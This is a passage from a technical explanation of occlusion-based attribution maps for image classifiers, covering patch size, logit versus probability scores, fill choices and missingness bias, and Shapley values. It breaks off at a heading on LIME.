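Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, demonstrated the effect of patch size with a tennis ball on a black 224-pixel background. They slid patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over one image with a ball 19 pixels wide and another with a ball 84 pixels wide. On the small ball, the marked region kept growing with the patch until it was larger than the ball, as expected, since a 53-pixel patch touches a 19-pixel ball at 71 horizontal positions. On the large ball, the three smallest patches gave blank maps because enough of the ball stayed visible for the network to recognise it wherever the patch was.

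The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the experimenter may not know in advance. A blank map could mean that the network doesn't need any one part of the image, or just that the patch was too small.

Bansal and colleagues also tested 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Changing the patch from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely changed how the maps looked. But when they located the object by drawing a box around the bright part of each map, the accuracy of the location varied by about 10% of its average.

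Most published patch sizes are chosen by how the resulting map looks. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels on a picture of a tiger cat and chooses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) finds that the map concentrates on the main subject only with larger patches. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) removes single pixels. Even this changes the prediction slightly, but the pattern of pixels that raise or lower the score is hard to interpret. It seems safest to run two or three sizes and trust only what appears in all the maps.

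### Logits and probabilities

The score s can be the class's logit or its probability after softmax, and the two can give quite different maps. Sarpong and Commey's survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), defines occlusion with the logit. Zeiler and Fergus plot the probability, as do Bansal and colleagues.

If the other classes' logits stay the same, the probability depends only on how far the class is ahead of its rivals. Let g be the class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(s) over all the other classes. Softmax then reduces to

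p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

Here is what happens when a patch lowers the logit by exactly 2 in four different photographs:

| g before | g after | Probability before | Probability after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 99.97% | 99.75% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| −4 | −6 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |

A faint probability map may therefore mean only that the probability was close to 1 before any patch was applied. The same curve distorts the comparison between patches in a single photograph. If g starts at 8, a patch that lowers the logit by 4 lowers the probability by 1.8 percentage points, and one that lowers the logit by 8 lowers the probability by 50. The first patch has half the effect on the logit but would be almost invisible on the map.

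A patch usually changes the logits of rival classes too, which complicates things further. One example is a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, given to a network that has only these two classes. The logits in this example are made up.

| Patch hides | Pomeranian logit | Tennis ball logit | Drop in Pomeranian logit | Pomeranian probability | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | – | 88% | – |
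| The dog's face | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 38 |
| Fuzzy texture that counts towards both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0 |
| The ball | 6 | 2 | 0 | 98% | −10 |

The logit is better for finding what supports a class, while the probability is better for finding what supports the network's decision. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit map can highlight a region, like the fuzzy texture, that doesn't help separate the classes. The difference between two logits is more useful than either one alone for a question like "why Pomeranian and not tennis ball?"

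### What a negative value means

A negative value means that the score rose when the patch covered that part of the image. On a probability map, the likely cause is a rival class, like the tennis ball in the last row of the table. *Grad-CAM* suggests that a rise in the score for its cat picture may also be due to other, confusing classes.

A negative value on a logit map can't come from a rival class in this way, because the class's own logit has risen. Either the hidden region had been lowering that logit or the patch's fill raised it, and the map alone can't show which.

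Occlusion maps have no standard colour scheme. Fleuret uses red where hiding a region lowers the score and blue where it raises it, while *Grad-CAM* does the opposite. Zeiler and Fergus plot the remaining probability rather than the drop, so the important regions are blue. Some methods discard the negative values. *Self-Taught Object Localization with Deep Networks* (Bazzani, Bergamo and colleagues, 2014) sets them all to zero, which makes sense for finding objects but hides regions that counted against the class.

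### The Pomeranian and the tennis ball

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion maps for convolutional networks in 2013, using the version of AlexNet whose first layer they had redesigned in the same paper. They slid a grey square over three test photographs. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity in the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

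The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label stays "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hides the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply, and if the ball is still visible, the top label becomes "tennis ball".

The change in the top prediction doesn't show that the network then "noticed" the ball, because "tennis ball" may have been in second place from the start and could have moved up without any change in its logit.

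The three photographs also show that the strongest feature map can be a poor guide to the classification:

| Photograph | Strongest fifth-layer feature map responds to | Correct class is most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Several objects, including a dog | Faces | The dog |

The fifth layer has 256 feature maps, and the fully connected layers weigh all of them for each class. A feature map can be very active and still have small weights for the class in question, or weights that cancel out. So if the most active unit responds to text, that doesn't show that the network recognised the car by its text.

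### Checking the deconvnet by occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus found aliasing in AlexNet's second layer using a deconvnet, which keeps the chosen activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. At each pooling layer, it puts the value back where the maximum came from, using positions (called switches) that the network stored during the forward pass. It then applies a ReLU, followed by the layer's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally. Repeating this layer by layer produces an image that looks like a small piece of the original photograph.

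*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that a deconvnet's backward pass matches the ordinary calculation of a gradient except at the ReLU step. The gradient calculation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet passes it back only if the signal itself is positive.

| Input on the way up | Signal coming back | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on |
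|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the worrying one. The unit was silent on this photograph, yet it still adds to the picture.

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to check their deconvnet pictures. In their examples, the feature map's activity fell strongly when the grey square covered the region that the deconvnet had drawn. They concluded that the picture shows what stimulates the feature map, and that this validates their other deconvnet pictures.

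The check works well for location but is much weaker for content, because a method that simply cut out the right piece of the photograph would also pass. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that the deconvnet mostly does something close to that. It partially recovers the input image, and the result is unrelated to the network's decision. Sarpong and Commey also list the deconvnet among the methods that fail a test in which the weights are replaced by random ones. These findings are compatible with the occlusion result, because the position of the activation and the switches already tie the picture to the right area. The picture can therefore be in the right place even if its details reveal little about what the unit detects.

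### Five dogs and their eyes

Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to test whether the network had learned to match parts, such as a dog's left eye, between different photographs. Nothing in its design does this.

They took five random photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part in each, such as the left eye. For photograph i, the change in a layer's activations is

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

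where xᵢ holds the original activations and x̃ᵢ the activations with the part hidden. They kept only the sign of each change and counted how often the signs disagreed between two photographs, a count called the Hamming distance. If four activations change by +, 0, −, + in one dog and +, 0, +, + in another, one sign in four disagrees. A low score means that hiding the part had a consistent effect across the dogs.

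| Hidden part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose score lower than random parts, which Zeiler and Fergus take as evidence of some correspondence. In layer 7 there is no clear difference, which they suggest may be because the upper layers are distinguishing between breeds.

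Five photographs of one kind of animal are a very small sample, and the nose result is not far outside the error ranges. I also think the comparison is flawed because layer 5 preserves information about position. If the five faces were in roughly the same place, hiding the left eye would affect the same part of the feature maps in every photograph, regardless of what was there. Random patches fall in different places, so they would score higher even if the network did not represent eyes at all. A better control would hide the same position in photographs that show different things there.

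Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, ran a much larger test without occlusion, on a network almost identical to AlexNet. They trained simple classifiers to name the part at a marked point, such as a cat's left eye, in photographs from 20 categories. The classifiers were right 56% of the time with fourth-layer activations as input, but only 20% with first-layer activations. The best result with SIFT, an older hand-designed description of image patches, was 51%. The middle layers therefore contain information about parts. The test doesn't show whether AlexNet uses that information to classify photographs, because the classifiers, unlike AlexNet, learned from labelled parts.

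### Measuring what a single unit sees

The score in the occlusion formula can be the activation of any unit inside the network instead of a class score, and the map then shows which pixels affect that unit.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used occlusion to measure receptive fields in two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places. For each unit, they picked the photographs that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They slid an 11×11 patch of random pixels over each photograph in steps of 3, making about 5,000 altered copies of each. Then they shifted the resulting maps of the change in output to put the unit's strongest response at the centre, and averaged them.

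The table compares the measured and theoretical widths in the ImageNet network, in pixels. The last column is the square of their ratio.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width | Share of theoretical area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 89% |
| Second pooling | 67 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 30% |
| Convolution 3 | 99 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 27% |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
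| Last pooling | 195 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 13% |

The Places network gave nearly the same widths. A unit after the last pooling layer could in theory respond to most of the photograph, but in practice it depends mainly on about an eighth of that area.

This is partly because central pixels have more routes to the unit. With two layers of filters three pixels wide, the five input pixels reach the output by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. More layers make the central peak more pronounced. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the influence approaches a Gaussian curve and that the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one.

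Zhou and colleagues' widths apply to the photographs that activate each unit most strongly, and a unit might depend on a different area in other photographs. The choice of random pixels was deliberate. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) note in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks are very sensitive to edges, and that a plain grey square can add new ones. Researchers still measure receptive fields by sliding a patch over an image. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) moves a soft spot two pixels at a time, and the spot fades into the image to avoid sharp edges.

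### Does the network locate the object?

Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the network identifies where the object is or just uses its surroundings. They concluded that their examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene".

The maps show that, in these three photographs, the score depended heavily on the object, so the network wasn't using only the background. They don't show that the network represents where the object is. A classifier could cut the photograph into pieces, score each piece for how much it looks like a dog's face, and add up the scores. Hiding the face would lower the total, and the occlusion map would mark the face precisely, even though shuffling the pieces wouldn't change the total. The map shows the location only because the experimenter knows where the patch was.

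Three photographs are also too few to establish how often the network depends on the object. Even if Zeiler and Fergus had drawn them at random, a network that depended on the object in only 37% of photographs would still do so in all three about 5% of the time.

Counterexamples are easy to find. In Fleuret's picture of a penguin, the ice matters a lot and the penguin doesn't. When Bazzani and colleagues hid a bald eagle from AlexNet, the score dropped only slightly. They think the network probably relied on the background, for example its colours, which tend to appear with eagles in the training photographs.

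Occlusion results may also vary between networks. Butkus and colleagues made occlusion maps for networks they had trained under different size limits. Networks with a strong penalty on depth relied on features spread across the image, while less restricted ones relied mainly on parts such as a dog's face. But the shallow networks were also less accurate, and the trend was small among networks of equal accuracy.

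Bazzani and colleagues came closest to properly counting how often this method finds the object. They slid boxes of several sizes over ImageNet validation photographs and used the drops in score to propose where the object was. A proposal counted as correct if its overlap with the object's true bounding box was at least half of the area the two covered together. With one proposal per photograph, the success rate was 18 percentage points lower than that of their own method, which also uses drops in score but merges neighbouring regions that look alike and have similar effects.

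Much of that gap may come from what occlusion measures. *Hide-and-Seek* (2018) notes that hiding regions of a trained network's input finds only the most distinctive parts of an object. If a dog's face takes up 30% of the box around the whole dog, a perfect box around the face scores 0.3 and counts as a miss, even if the classifier depends on the face.

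## What to put in place of the hidden region

An occlusion map depends partly on what the experimenter puts over the hidden pixels. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square, while Zhou and colleagues used random pixels to avoid adding edges. Either way, the network receives a complete image, and its score can change because of the new content as well as the loss of the old.

### Why a pixel can't be left out

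A filter's response is a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, so every pixel under the filter must have a value. An experimenter can come closest to removing a pixel by setting it to zero, which takes its term out of the sum. In AlexNet, zero corresponds to the average of the training images, a dull grey, so there is no particular reason to treat black as neutral.

Even filling the hidden region with zeros has side effects. If the filter 1, 0, −1 slides over a plain bright area with the values 40, 40, 40, 40, 40, its responses are 0, 0, 0. If zeros replace the last two pixels, the responses become 0, 40, 40. A grey patch on a plain white wall therefore creates four edges, which form a square. Where a first-layer filter covers only zeros, its response equals its bias. If the bias is positive, it passes through the ReLU, so the next layer still receives a signal from the hidden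 region.

The drop on the map is then roughly

D = evidence lost + reaction to the fill

and a single measurement can't separate the two. Researchers call the error from the reaction to the fill missingness bias.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, estimated how much the fill itself affects a classifier's output by sliding a 53×53 patch over 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting only positions outside the box around the object. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average with a grey patch and by 0.04 with an inpainter, a model that fills a gap to match its surroundings. Some of the 0.09 is probably genuine, since classifiers do use backgrounds, but about half of it disappeared with the less conspicuous fill.

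One photograph shows how misleading a grey fill can be. A ResNet-50 gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square reduced this to 0.391, but greying out pieces of the background, with the car still visible, reduced it to 0.003.

### Colours, noise and blur

Each fill corresponds to a different what-if question about the photograph.

| Fill | Question | Main drawback |
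|---|---|---|
| Grey or another single colour | What if a flat square covered this region? | Adds edges and a shape, and the colour may favour some classes |
| Random noise | What if static covered it? | Adds fine texture |
| Blur | What if it were out of focus? | Keeps broad shapes and colours |
| The region's own mean colour | What if it lost its detail but kept its colour? | Hardly changes a plain region |
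| Patches from other photographs | What if it contained part of another scene? | Adds edges and unrelated objects |
| Inpainting or conditional sampling | What if it contained something its surroundings suggest? | Can bring back the hidden evidence |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses the assumptions behind different choices of replacement. These assumptions are easy to overlook because the maps all look like the same kind of picture.

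Agarwal and Nguyen compared four of the fills by replacing every pixel of the bird in 1,000 photographs and running the results through the Inception-v3 classifier.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Noise has the lowest figure but isn't necessarily the best fill, because it may have disturbed the network more than grey did without hiding the bird any better. The 8.9% for inpainting is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so either the network could identify some species from the background or traces of the bird remained. The masks followed the bird's outline, which stayed visible under blur, grey and noise. An ordinary occlusion map uses a square patch that doesn't trace the object, so grey may hide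 evidence better there than it did here.

A more basic problem with blur is that it leaves some of the evidence for the class in place. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 correctly classified photographs from edge to edge, the average probability of the right class was still 0.32. Broad shapes and colours survive the blur, so a map made with it will understate their importance.

The region's mean colour can be an even weaker replacement. Some versions of LIME, a method that hides many regions at once, use it. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) divided a photograph that a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability into irregular segments. When they filled all but one segment with their mean colours, the probability fell only to 77%, compared with 9% when they used black. Neighbouring segments have different mean colours,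 so the edges between them remain, and small segments are often nearly uniform already, so filling them changes little.

They then compared eight ways of colouring segments on 100 ImageNet photographs. Black, white, red, green, blue, pink and random colours all changed the top prediction by similar amounts. The mean colour changed it much less, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller. This is good evidence against using the mean colour, but it doesn't show that the other seven are interchangeable, because two fills can have the same average effect and still mark different regions as important.

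### Prediction difference analysis

Another approach is to try many fills and average the results. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, treat the hidden region as unknown and average the network's output over what the region might have contained. If w is the content of the region and r is the rest of the photograph, the probability of class c without the region is

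p(c | r) = Σ p(w | r) · p(c | r, w)

The sum runs over all possible contents. The factor p(w | r) is how likely a content is given the rest of the photograph, and p(c | r, w) is the network's output with that content in place. The region's score, called the weight of evidence, compares the odds with and without it:

WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | r), where odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose the network gives "ostrich" a probability of 90% for the original photograph, or odds of 9. Suppose also that, judging by its surroundings, a hidden patch could contain one of two things. The first has a 75% chance of being there and would keep the network's probability at 90%, while the second has a 25% chance and would lower it to 50%. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, or odds of 4, so the patch's weight of evidence is log₂(9/4), about 1.2. A negative value would mean that the patch was evidence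 against "ostrich".

The natural logarithm of a class's odds is g, the margin by which that class leads its rivals, so the score doesn't flatten out near certainty as a probability does. A drop in probability from 99.97% to 99.75% has a weight of evidence of about 2.9.

For ImageNet photographs, the procedure is:

1. Choose a 10×10 patch and the 14×14 patch around it.
2. Draw new content for the inner patch from a statistical model of 14×14 patches, given the 96 pixels in the surrounding ring.
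3. Run the altered photograph through the network, repeat for ten draws, and average the probabilities.
4. Calculate the weight of evidence and add it to the total of every pixel in the inner patch.
5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

Using only the ring is an approximation, which Zintgraf and colleagues justify by pointing out that a pixel depends most strongly on its close neighbours. Their statistical model is a multivariate normal distribution. If q is the content of the ring, the average content of the inner patch is

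μ(w) + C(w, q) C(q, q)⁻¹ (q − μ(q))

where μ is the average over many patches and C holds the covariances between pixels. This model knows only about pairs of pixels, so it is better at continuing a patch of sky than at completing a beak.

They compared conditional sampling with a cruder method, marginal sampling, which fills the hidden region with the same area from other photographs and ignores the surroundings. On a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more on the object.

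With conditional sampling, a region scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A low score can therefore mean that the region doesn't matter or that it is easy to predict. If the surroundings completely determine the hidden content, every draw will equal the original and the weight of evidence will be zero, even if the network relies only on that region.

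The method is also slow. A 10×10 patch has 46,225 positions on a 224-pixel image, so ten draws at each position require 462,250 forward passes. One photograph took about 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. In a picture of a hot-air balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky than the other two networks did. Another drawback, which Sarpong and Commey mention, is that someone has to supply the model of what the hidden region could contain.

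### When an inpainter restores the evidence

A neural generator can fill the hidden region better than a normal distribution can. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang, Creager and colleagues look for the region that would change the classifier's output most if "plausible alternative values" replaced it. To compare fills, they removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in six ways, and measured the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. That probability was highest with two neural generators and much lower with the average colour, blur or random colours.

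Chang and colleagues counted a high probability as success, because removing random pixels shouldn't destroy the object's identity. In the bird test, Agarwal and Nguyen counted low accuracy as success. Each criterion makes sense for the masks in its test. The inpainter could reconstruct an object from what remained after random pixels were removed, but it had only background to continue when the whole bird was removed. An occlusion patch usually falls between these two cases. When it covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car.

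Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Suppose each of a dog's eyes adds 2 to the "dog" logit and a patch covers the left one. If the fill contributes nothing, the logit drops by 2, which measures the eye's contribution. An inpainter that has learned what faces look like will paint another eye, and the logit won't change. The lack of change reasonably indicates that the eye adds nothing the rest of the face doesn't already imply, but it doesn't prove that the network ignores eyes.

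The result also depends on how good the inpainter is. With the same classifier, a weaker inpainter might paint fur instead of an eye, and the map would then mark the eye as important. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's quality limits their method, though they expect the method to improve as generators do.

Inpainters can also add evidence where there was none. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the background from 50 bird photographs and had their inpainter fill it in, a task it wasn't trained for. It added feathers and beaks to the background. It worked much better when they removed the bird instead.

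For sliding patches, inpainting brought a modest measured benefit over grey. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the bright part of each map and compared it with the true box around the object. The error rate was 41.9% with grey and 38.95% with inpainting. A box around the whole photograph did about as well (the paper gives its error rate as both 38.56% and 39.7%). The inpainted maps varied less with patch size on two of three similarity measures. Inpainting took 0.2 seconds per 512-pixel image on a graphics card, so at that rate their 4,356 patch positions would take nearly 15 minutes.

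Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that inpainting replaces a feature without removing it, and that a picture can look natural to people and still be unusual for the network. They prefer to use a simple fill and multiply the network's probability by an "inlier score". The score runs from 0, if the masked image is as unusual for the network as an entirely grey one, to 1, if it is as typical as the original. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) uses synthetic stand-ins called knockoffs, with the aim of improving on existing generative fills.

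Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested common fills against two requirements. A fill should remove information, which they measured by how far the logits fell as the fill covered more of the image. It should also keep the image similar to the network's usual inputs, which they measured by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the nearest ordinary image. None of the fills they tested did well on both, and inpainting didn't solve the problem.

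They also covered the whole image with each fill, a check that anyone can repeat. A neutral fill should give every class nearly the same logit, but with most of the fills, the network confidently predicted a class.

Their own solution is to generate an image that brings every activation in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. The logits then equal the last layer's biases, so no class gets support from the image. They report that this image is a better compromise than existing fills, but each network needs its own version, which complicates comparisons between networks. A patch cut from this image and pasted onto a photograph will presumably still have edges.

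### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The most thorough study of missingness bias is *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022). They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel patches and removed progressively more patches, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first. They judged salience from the gradients of a ResNet-50.

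They compared two networks of similar size: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and ViT-S, a vision transformer. For ResNet-50, they painted the missing patches black. ViT-S computes a list of numbers for each patch, called a token, which includes the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so they dropped the tokens of the missing patches.

With a random half of the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A grid with black squares looks a bit like a crossword. ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so loss of evidence is unlikely to be the main reason for the changes. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original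 ones.

Agarwal and Nguyen had seen the same drift with grey fill. In 100,000 images in which LIME had greyed out random segments, about 20.5% of the top predictions were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom).

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the colour of the fill affects which regions LIME ranks highest. They used eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or the maximum, and compared the top k patches for all 28 pairs of colours. Their measure of agreement was the Jaccard similarity:

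J = (patches in both lists) / (patches in either list)

Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. For ResNet-50, lists from different fill colours agreed barely more than random lists. An analyst who switched the fill colour from black to blue would get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but they had to, because dropping a token involves no replacement colour. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they are right.

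These tests are much harsher than an ordinary occlusion map. A single 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel image and doesn't form a grid. Jain and colleagues found that the bias was weaker with very large patches and with blur, which leaves some of the original content visible. A sliding patch should therefore cause less bias than LIME's masks, although even a patch covering under 6% of the image produced the average change of 0.09 outside the object.

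### Training with masks and dropping tokens

One remedy is to train the network on masked images, so that the masked test images resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. As patches were removed, it kept its original predictions for much longer than a network trained without masking. This approach requires access to the training data and a full training run, which took about 20 hours on four graphics cards. Researchers also use the same idea, called remove-and-retrain, to evaluate attribution maps.

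Dropping tokens needs no retraining. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends it and says it causes no missingness bias, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the main comparison by Jain and colleagues, the networks differed in architecture as well as in how patches were removed. When Jain and colleagues also tried black patches on ViT-S, the bias was already much lower than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further. So part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself.

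Token dropping also restricts the shape of the mask. Jain and colleagues drop every token that a hidden region touches, so a 32-pixel patch that isn't lined up with the token grid can remove nine tokens, or 48×48 pixels, which is more than twice the intended area. The method also can't be used on AlexNet, which has no tokens.

### How MCal corrects the logits

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a cheaper remedy called MCal. It leaves the network's weights alone and adds a small correction to its output. If z is the list of m logits for a masked image, the corrected logits are

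R(z) = Wz + b

where W is an m×m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. To find W and b, they run pairs of complete and masked images through the network. Training adjusts the correction until the corrected logits for the masked image predict, as often as possible, the class that the network chose for the complete one. The training objective is convex, meaning that it has no local minima to get stuck in, so ordinary gradient descent finds the best correction of this form.

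For example, suppose a scan has logits of 3 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy". Black patches on irrelevant areas lower the "tumour" logit by 2, and the prediction flips to "healthy". If this happens consistently, the training will teach the model to add about 2 to the "tumour" logit, which restores the original prediction.

The size of the bias depends on how much of the image is hidden, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. Their measure of bias compares the share of masked images assigned to each class, q(c), with the share of complete images, p(c):

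bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c))

If a network classifies half the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. On one of three collections of medical images, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. Filling with the average colour gave a bias of 0.097, and changing the transformer to ignore the masked patches gave 0.150. Retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal's correction didn't reduce accuracy at any level of masking and took seconds to fit.

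Ignoring missing data didn't always help outside vision either. On two tabular datasets, a decision-tree program's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse, which is another reason to doubt that dropping an input is automatically neutral.

The bias score counts only class totals, so it can miss changes in individual predictions. If masking changed the predictions for half the tumour scans to "healthy" and for an equal number of healthy scans to "tumour", the score would be zero.

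The training target is a bigger concern. MCal learns to recover the original prediction from every masked image, even when the mask covers the tumour. The prediction should change in those cases, and restoring it hides a real loss of evidence. Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and a related method, SHAP, gave better explanations of corrected models. They tested this by keeping only the top-ranked regions and measuring how much of the model's confidence remained. Some improvement on this test is expected, because MCal trains the model to keep its prediction when parts of the image are missing.

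It is also unclear how much MCal would improve an occlusion map. When there are many classes, Sridhar and colleagues suggest using only the diagonal of W to avoid overfitting, because a full correction for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 1,001,000 parameters. Each class's corrected logit is then its old logit times a constant, plus another constant. If the multiplier is positive, every patch position keeps its rank, and only the scale and level of the map change. Changing the ranking of a logit map takes a full matrix, which could, for example, adjust the "dog" logit when the "crossword puzzle" logit rises. All the image tests used a vision transformer, so it is still not known whether MCal works for convolutional networks.

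### Whether the map still describes the original network

A new fill changes what the occlusion test measures but leaves the network as it was. Training with masks produces a different network, and Jain and colleagues warn that findings about the retrained network may not hold for the original. Sridhar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that MCal turns the classifier into a new one, which they intend people to use in place of the old. A map of the corrected classifier describes the system that makes a hospital's predictions only if the hospital has switched to that classifier.

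Two classifiers can give the same output for every complete photograph and still depend on different parts of it. Suppose one gets 4 points of its "dog" logit from the head and none from the body, while the other gets 2 from each. Both give the whole dog 4, but hiding the head leaves the first with 0 and the second with 2. Training with half the patches missing probably makes a network split its evidence more evenly, because the head is often hidden. An occlusion map of the retrained network would then understate how much the original depends on the head.

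Another option is to keep the original network and a simple fill, and measure how much masking alone reduces accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares masks over regions that seem important for the task with masks of the same total size over random regions. Masking the chosen regions reduced accuracy more in every combination of network and dataset except one. If random masks had reduced it just as much, the drop would have been poor evidence that the chosen regions mattered. Random regions can contain evidence too, so the control is imperfect. The paper also treats these tests as inconclusive because masking can make images unlike those the network was trained on.

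## Hiding several regions at once

Even with a perfect fill, hiding one patch at a time can be misleading. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the "dog" logit is 10 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. A patch that covers one dog leaves the other visible, so the logit never changes and the map is blank. In another photograph, the "bicycle" logit is 10 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either wheel lowers the logit by 10, so the map attributes a total of 20 to the wheels, although covering both would lower the logit by only 10.

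To compare methods on cases like these, let u(S) be the score when only the regions in a set S are visible, and let D be the set of all regions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, express 26 methods in this notation. Occlusion is one of the simplest:

a(i) = u(D) − u(D without i)

This is what region i contributes when all the other regions are present. One could equally start from a fully hidden image and reveal only region i, which gives u({i}) − u(∅). By that measure, each dog scores 10 and each wheel 0, the reverse of the occlusion result.

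### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For an image, we start with every region hidden, reveal the regions one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score changes when region i appears. The average change over all possible orders is the region's Shapley value.

| | If the left one appears first | If the right one appears first | Shapley value |
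|---|---|---|---|
| Left dog adds | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Left wheel adds | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The right dog and the right wheel also get 5 each, so both photographs now have the correct total of 10. Written as a sum over sets, with d as the number of regions, the value is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [u(S with i) − u(S)]

where S runs over every set that leaves out region i, and |S| is the number of regions in it.

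Shapley values always add up to u(D) − u(∅), and a region that never changes the score gets zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also stress consistency, which means that a region's value can't fall if the network changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before in every context. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of regional effects, only Shapley values combine these properties. They call the application to predictions SHAP.

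Despite these guarantees, a Shapley map gives the dogs and the wheels the same values, although the dogs are interchangeable and the wheels are not. With only two regions, the Shapley value is the average of the two simple measures above. Reporting them separately is more informative because they are 0 and 10 for a dog but 10 and 0 for a wheel.

The guarantees also apply to u, which depends on the fill. Sarpong and Commey point out that replacing absent features without regard to the visible ones gives different Shapley values from conditioning on the visible ones, unless the features are independent. If a network responds only to region A, but A can always be predicted from region B, a grey fill gives B no credit. Conditional sampling gives B half the credit, even though the network ignores B, because showing B alone restores A.

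An image with 49 regions has 2⁴⁹ possible sets, or about 563 trillion, which is too many to test. In practice, people estimate the result by averaging over a sample of random orders. A hundred orders take about 4,800 forward passes.

### LIME fits a line to random maskings

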